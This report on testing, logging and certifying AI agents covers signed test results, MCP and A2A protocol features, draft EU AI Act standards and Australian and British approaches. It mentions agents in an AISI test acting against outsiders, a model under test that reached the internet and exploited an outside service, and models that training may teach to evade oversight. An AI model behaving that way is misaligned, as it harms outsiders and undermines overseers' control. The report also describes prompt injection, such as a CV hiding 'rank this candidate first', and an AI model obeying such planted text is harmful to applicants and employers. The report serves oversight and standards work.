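| Test protocol | Title and version | Lets a reader look up the method |
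| Results | 4 wrong refunds in 1,000; 2 successful hijackings in 400 attempts | Gives figures that a client can compare with its own limits |
| Conditions | Domestic payments of up to $100, invoices in English | Discourages claims about untested work |
| Date and expiry | 12 October 2026 to 12 January 2027 | Limits reliance on old results |
| Place to check for withdrawal | An address that the tester runs | Lets the tester cancel a result that turns out to be wrong |

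The payment company's software could then, for instance, automatically refuse requests from any agent without a current result from a tester on the company's list. A2A's extension mechanism could carry the statement. A2A also lets an agent offer a fuller card to clients that have logged in, where a vendor could put details it doesn't want attackers to read.

A signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it. If the vendor signs its own results, they are little better as evidence than its list of skills. A tester's signature is better evidence, but only if the tester is competent and independent, and certificates such as AIUC-1 face the same difficulty. Vendors could also commission several tests and attach only the best result. Testers could prevent this by publishing a list of every test they complete, including failures.

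Readers also need to know what counts as a failure. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a shared format in which each claim about an agent must cite evidence of a specified kind. It defines 58 behaviours to test for, such as acting on an instruction from an untrusted source. To prove that an agent did so, a record must cite something the agent itself wrote or did, because the untrusted instruction alone proves only that someone tried to manipulate the agent. A language-model judge's verdict never counts as proof, however many judges agree. It can trigger human review but can't block the agent's release on its own.

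These rules are a sensible response to the errors of automated judges, and other software can recompute a record's conclusions from the evidence it cites. However, a claim that counts as proven can still be false if the log behind it is wrong. The format is also the proposal of one researcher, who works for an evaluation company, so it would need support from other testers before a client could expect to find it on an Agent Card.

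### Logs that don't depend on the agent

The protocols could also help people check afterwards what an agent did. MCP only recommends that clients log their use of tools, but two changes in the July version would make good logs easier to keep. The first standardises the labels that follow a request from one system to the next. If each system records them, an investigator can line up the refund agent's request, the tool call and the bank's response in a single trace. The second phases out MCP's Logging feature, and the maintainers recommend general-purpose logging and tracing software in its place.

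The second change requires every MCP request over the web to include the operation and the tool's name in its header, and servers reject a request if its header and body don't match. A gateway between the agent and the server can therefore count calls to the refund tool without reading the body of each message. It could also record every call and enforce the firm's daily limit. The gateway can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, so the firm would also have to block other routes to the bank, such as a web browser.

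When agents from different companies work together, one company's trace normally stops where the other agent's work begins. A standard could require both companies to keep their logs for a fixed period and show them to an auditor after an incident. It could also require a current signed test result for any agent with access to payments. The logs and test results would be more useful together. For example, if the tester found errors in 0.4% of refunds and the logs show 2%, the agent or its work has probably changed, and the tester can withdraw the result before it expires.

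### Why a signed result goes out of date

Expiry dates solve only part of the problem, because an agent's behaviour depends on the tools it uses, and those can change before a test result expires. A new tool may have a confusing description, or return text with planted instructions that the tester never tried. If an agent is connected to 12 tool servers, and each changes at random about once every 30 days, the first change comes after two and a half days on average, and the chance of no change in a week is only about 6%. If any change voided the test result, the agent would hardly ever have a valid one.

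As with updates to the agent itself, a standard could require a short test after a minor change, such as a new description for a search tool, and the full set of tests after a major one, such as a new tool that moves money. MCP already recommends that servers list their tools in the same order each time, mainly so that clients can store the list. The consistent order would also let a client calculate a digest of the list and compare it with the one in the signed statement. This would detect a new tool or a reworded description, but not a change in the code behind an unchanged description.

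Opacity causes a harder problem, because a client can verify the signature on a statement but can't see whether the agent that answers is the one the tester examined. A vendor could pass the test with an expensive model and serve customers with a cheap one. Special hardware can confirm which software a machine is running, but many vendors call a model on another company's servers, so that company would have to provide confirmation too. Testers could check more cheaply by sending the agent unannounced tasks through its public A2A address and comparing its results with those in the statement. They would need enough tasks to detect a difference, and the tasks would have to look like ordinary customers' requests.

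Delegation weakens the evidence further. If the payment company's agent passes the search to a third agent, the signed result doesn't cover the agent that does the work. A client could demand a valid statement from every agent in the chain, but A2A doesn't let it see which agents those are. The firm might do better to prohibit further delegation for anything involving money, though with an opaque agent it would have to rely on the contract to enforce that.

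## European standards under the AI Act, and what other governments ask for

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who sells certain AI systems in the EU, whereas a contract or a signed test result binds only the companies that agree to it. The Act leaves most of the technical detail, including how to test the systems, to standards that are behind schedule.

The Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that its legal duties depend on the work it does, whatever its design. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk and must meet the full set of technical requirements. The refund agent normally isn't high-risk, so its vendor mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, and to obey other laws, such as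 those on personal data. The paper concludes that no EU law requires the vendor of a software-only agent of this kind to show, before selling it, that it won't harm people in normal use.

### How a harmonised standard works

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write more detailed standards. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draws on more than 1,000 experts. National standards bodies and others comment on each draft in a public enquiry. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

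Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider can show compliance another way, but must then argue that it meets the Act's generally worded requirements.

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. Partly for this reason, legislators postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues, gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment took effect, six days before companies would have had to comply.

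Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the main drafts. The table adds later notices from the standards bodies and the Parliament's briefing. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published by October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
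| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283, prEN 18284 | Bias; datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

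Nannini and colleagues expect the presumption under a related EU cybersecurity law to start 6 to 12 months after a standard is published. If the logging standard is published at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, its presumption will start between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. Recruitment agents have to comply from 2 December 2027, so the presumption might start only days before that date, or up to six months after it. The later review may be shorter because the Commission also looks at drafts before the enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

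To save time, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final formal vote on the most delayed drafts if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A national body could therefore point out that a draft neglects agents' tools and still see the first edition published without a fix. The European Ombudsman has also asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, in a request announced on 27 November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

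### What the drafts would require of an agent that chains tools

Suppose a recruitment agent reads CVs, looks up applicants in the employer's database, ranks them, books interviews with the best and emails the rest a rejection.

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence*, would have the provider identify the agent's vulnerabilities and the threats to it, choose measures against each relevant kind of attack, and test those measures. It defines indirect prompt injection, which would include an applicant hiding the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV. The testing chapter covers red-teaming, assumptions about what the attacker knows, acceptance criteria, and the events that trigger a new test. This is a good list, because CAISI's hijacking study showed why testers need adaptive attacks and repeat tests.

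The draft has much less on tools. Its contents page shows about two pages on poisoned training data, about one on threats to generative models, and no heading for agents, tools or permissions. Nannini and colleagues consider permissions the critical control. If the agent only needs to read the applicant database, its connection should offer no command to change or delete records, whatever the prompt says. The draft's general measures may cover such a restriction, but a provider could also treat it as conventional cybersecurity, which the draft leaves out. The draft is also about attacks by outsiders, and nobody attacked the agents in AISI's July test, so a standard like this probably wouldn't have covered what the agents did.

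CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more demanding. An authority or the provider must be able to use the logs to reconstruct how the system was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. Where harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for somebody to identify the harm and its source. An event can also be something that should have happened but didn't, such as an application the agent never opened.

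But the draft's examples of events, such as temperature readings, device states and changes in accuracy, don't include tool calls. A provider could log all the events in these examples and still be unable to tell which database query led to a rejection. In the draft, harm means damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. Discrimination against an applicant therefore counts as harm, but a refund paid to the wrong customer usually wouldn't.

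DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists sections on human oversight that cover reaction times, overloaded supervisors, and automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests. A person must be able to disregard, override or reverse what the system does, or put it into a safe state. Reversal is the difficult one for agents, because a recruiter can correct a system's ranking of candidates but can't unsend a rejection that an agent has sent. Nannini and colleagues argue that where an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk, a person has to be able to step in before it happens, not just review it afterwards.

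If a hiring agent proposes 400 rejections a day and each needs two minutes of real attention, checking them takes more than 13 hours of staff time. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the disputed action, so that the agent can go on booking interviews while someone considers a rejection. This reduces the delay, but staff still have to review just as many rejections. The researchers also warn that training may teach models to evade oversight, so the controls have to work from outside the model.

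The biggest uncertainty is whether there will be a general standard for accuracy. In January, part 2 of prEN 18229 was due to cover accuracy and robustness. By July, part 2 was about transparency. Luxembourg's list that month had no general accuracy standard, only narrower ones on evaluating computer vision, language processing, and tasks such as classification. The list covers only major standards, so an accuracy draft may exist under another number. If it doesn't, providers will have no general standard for showing how often an agent is right.

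Nannini and colleagues identify three further gaps in the programme: agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between sessions, and tools that an agent finds for itself. A provider could follow every planned standard and still have no presumption of conformity for any of these.

### One recruitment agent under the Act

A software firm builds the recruitment agent on another company's model and sells it to a supermarket chain. The software firm is the agent's provider and has most of the duties. The model's developer has separate duties for the model, and the supermarket is the deployer.

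The supermarket becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the agent or modifies it substantially. It also becomes the provider if it starts ranking applicants with a general office assistant that wasn't high-risk. Nannini and colleagues advise vendors of general-purpose agents to exclude such uses in both the software and the contract, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee.

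The software firm must carry out a conformity assessment before the sale. For recruitment, the Act prescribes internal control, which means the firm checks its own agent and needs no outside test. The Act sets no pass mark, so the firm chooses the metrics and thresholds in advance. To look for bias, it could give the agent 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. It should also test the agent on CVs with planted instructions, reconstruct some decisions from the logs, and check that a recruiter can overrule the agent in time.

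If the agent later gains a new tool, it may need a new assessment. The Act requires one after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the agent's purpose. Adding a second calendar program would not count if the first assessment covered it. Adding a web search that looks up applicants' social media probably would, because it brings in new personal data, new sources of bias, and new places for attackers to plant instructions. If the supermarket adds the search itself, it may become the provider and have to do the new assessment.

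This definition gives firms a reason to list a wide range of future changes in their documentation. A provider could write that the agent may use "any read-only business tool" and treat every such tool it adds later as planned. To support that statement, it would have to test tools in combination, because reading a stranger's CV and sending email are each fairly safe alone but risky together. Twelve tools make 66 pairs to test, and a thirteenth adds 12 more.

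Nannini and colleagues describe a simpler check from Spain's data protection authority. An agent without human oversight shouldn't combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous actions that affect people. The recruitment agent combines all three, so it would need human oversight under this check.

An agent can also change without a new tool, for instance as its memory fills with past hiring decisions. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated versions of the tool list, memory and rules, comparing the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing when it drifts past a set limit. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on sale in the EU if nobody can trace its drift. This follows from the Act's logic, since a firm that can't detect a change can't know whether its assessment still applies. They wrote in April, before the postponement,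 so for recruitment agents the argument will matter from December 2027.

### Products, management systems and people

Accreditation bodies treat the certification of products, management systems and persons as separate activities because each needs different evidence and skills. A product certifier tests samples against a specification, a management-system auditor reads records and interviews staff, and an examiner of persons sets and marks exams. JTC 21's work covers all three: a draft on cybersecurity for AI systems, EN 18286 on providers' quality management, and a published standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

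Certificates for products, management systems and people each suit an agent only in part. Firms buy agents like products, but a product certificate assumes that later units match the one tested. An agent's safety also depends on how the vendor handles updates and complaints, but good procedures don't prove that the current version ranks job applicants fairly, and a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Like a person, an agent does varied work and can take an exam, but exams for people rely on familiar links between skills, which may not hold for agents. A vendor can also replace a certified agent overnight with a different one under the same name, which can't happen with a certified accountant.

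Standards committees are still working out how to describe the AI systems they want to assess. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report, reviewed ways of assessing "AI-related objects". ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment* is only a proposal for a new standard.

The unfinished standard prEN 18285 could settle some of this for Europe. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* describes it as procedures for providers of high-risk systems, covering both internal control and assessment by a notified body (a government-approved outside assessor). But StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework* lists the standard's main readers as organisations that develop and run certification schemes. The recruitment firm needs procedures for providers, with enough detail to show when an agent's new tool requires a fresh assessment.

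### The Code of Practice and the model underneath

The developer of the underlying model has no harmonised standard to follow, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested one. The Commission points developers to the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. The EU's AI Office takes the Code into account, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

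For models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, the Act requires model evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity. Under the Code, signatories assess dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They agree to use state-of-the-art evaluations, with enough elicitation to avoid underestimating the model. These evaluations can cover propensities as well as capabilities. In many cases signatories must bring in independent evaluators. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines another commitment, to assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

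These evaluations often use agents, but their purpose is to show the model's developer the worst that anyone could do with the model. The recruitment firm wants to know how one agent behaves with the firm's own tools and applicants. A model can do well in the developer's evaluations and still behave badly in the firm's agent. For example, a bias test of the bare model would miss the extra bias that *Safety Under Scaffolding* found when a model ran in a scaffold.

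Testing the agent can't replace testing the model either, since the recruitment firm doesn't see the training data or the other products built on the same model. The Act connects the two by requiring the developer to supply technical documentation and the firm to include the model's known limitations in its own risk assessment. If the documentation omits a limitation, the firm is still responsible for managing the risk in its agent.

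### Australia's tests for government agents

Australia has taken a more direct route for its own agencies. An addendum on agents to the Australian Government's AI technical standard lists what agencies must evaluate:

- whether the agent copes with unexpected inputs and stays within its access limits;
- whether it picks the right tool, passes accurate values to it, and recovers from faults;
- how it interacts with the systems and data around it;
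- whether it stores and retrieves information in memory correctly.

A tester checking a government department's recruitment agent would confirm that the agent attaches each score to the right applicant and doesn't recall one applicant's details while judging another. The headings visible in the European cybersecurity draft are much less specific about tools. The underlying standard also requires agencies to have people verify the test design, and to test logging and human control. Australian Government guidance treats these requirements as mandatory.

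The addendum's evaluation criteria don't specify a number of trials or a pass mark, so two agencies could both comply after very different amounts of testing. One listed item, "ensuring" that an agent's actions are safe, states an aim without a test for it. Another has agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning, though *The Horizon Gap* reported that models don't reliably improve by checking themselves without an outside signal. The duties apply only to government agencies, so a private employer could ignore them, but vendors that want government contracts will probably have to supply much of the evidence.

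### Britain's debate on compulsory testing

Britain relies on AI companies to cooperate. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give AISI access to recent core models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this system to Parliament on 8 July but said the government's approach could eventually include legislation. Agents in an AISI test later acted against outsiders, but by August the government still hadn't committed to compulsory testing.

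Voluntary access works as long as the important developers agree to it. A law would cover a developer that refused, and could set consequences for models that do badly. It would also have to define what to test, which, as eWeek points out, could be the base model or an agent with its tools, credentials and network access. If the law covered only models, it would not apply to the recruitment agent. Covering every agent would bring in thousands of products, most of them harmless, and the law would have to specify whether each new tool requires another test.

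Another problem is that a duty to test before release might never apply to a model that only its developer uses, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Compulsory testing would also mean more tests that can go wrong, so a testing law would need rules for testers too. In August, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration at a security firm testing one of its models had let the model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service.

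### Fixing rules now or waiting

Those who favour waiting can argue that the EU postponed its high-risk rules so that companies would have standards and guidance before the rules applied, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Without them, a small firm has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. Writing a standard too early is also a problem, because a provider that passes an outdated test still gets the presumption of conformity. A European committee on browser security left out browsers with built-in agents because, according to Nannini and colleagues, experience was too limited and the technology too unstable to standardise.

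But agents may keep changing quickly for some time. Between the Commission's first request and the first published standard, the best models' time horizon grew from a few minutes to about a working week. Employers already use agents to screen applicants, and a better standard in 2028 won't help applicants whom agents wrongly reject this year.

It would probably be better to separate rules by how quickly they go out of date. Legislators could now settle requirements for logs, for permissions enforced outside the model, and for a person's approval before certain irreversible actions, because these depend little on which model a firm uses. Test tasks, attacks and pass marks go out of date much faster, so they belong in a separate document that is updated often. EU procedure makes this hard, because the Commission reviews a standard before citing it. If each review took 6 to 12 months and the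 list of attacks changed every quarter, there would be two to four newer lists by the time a provider could rely on the first.
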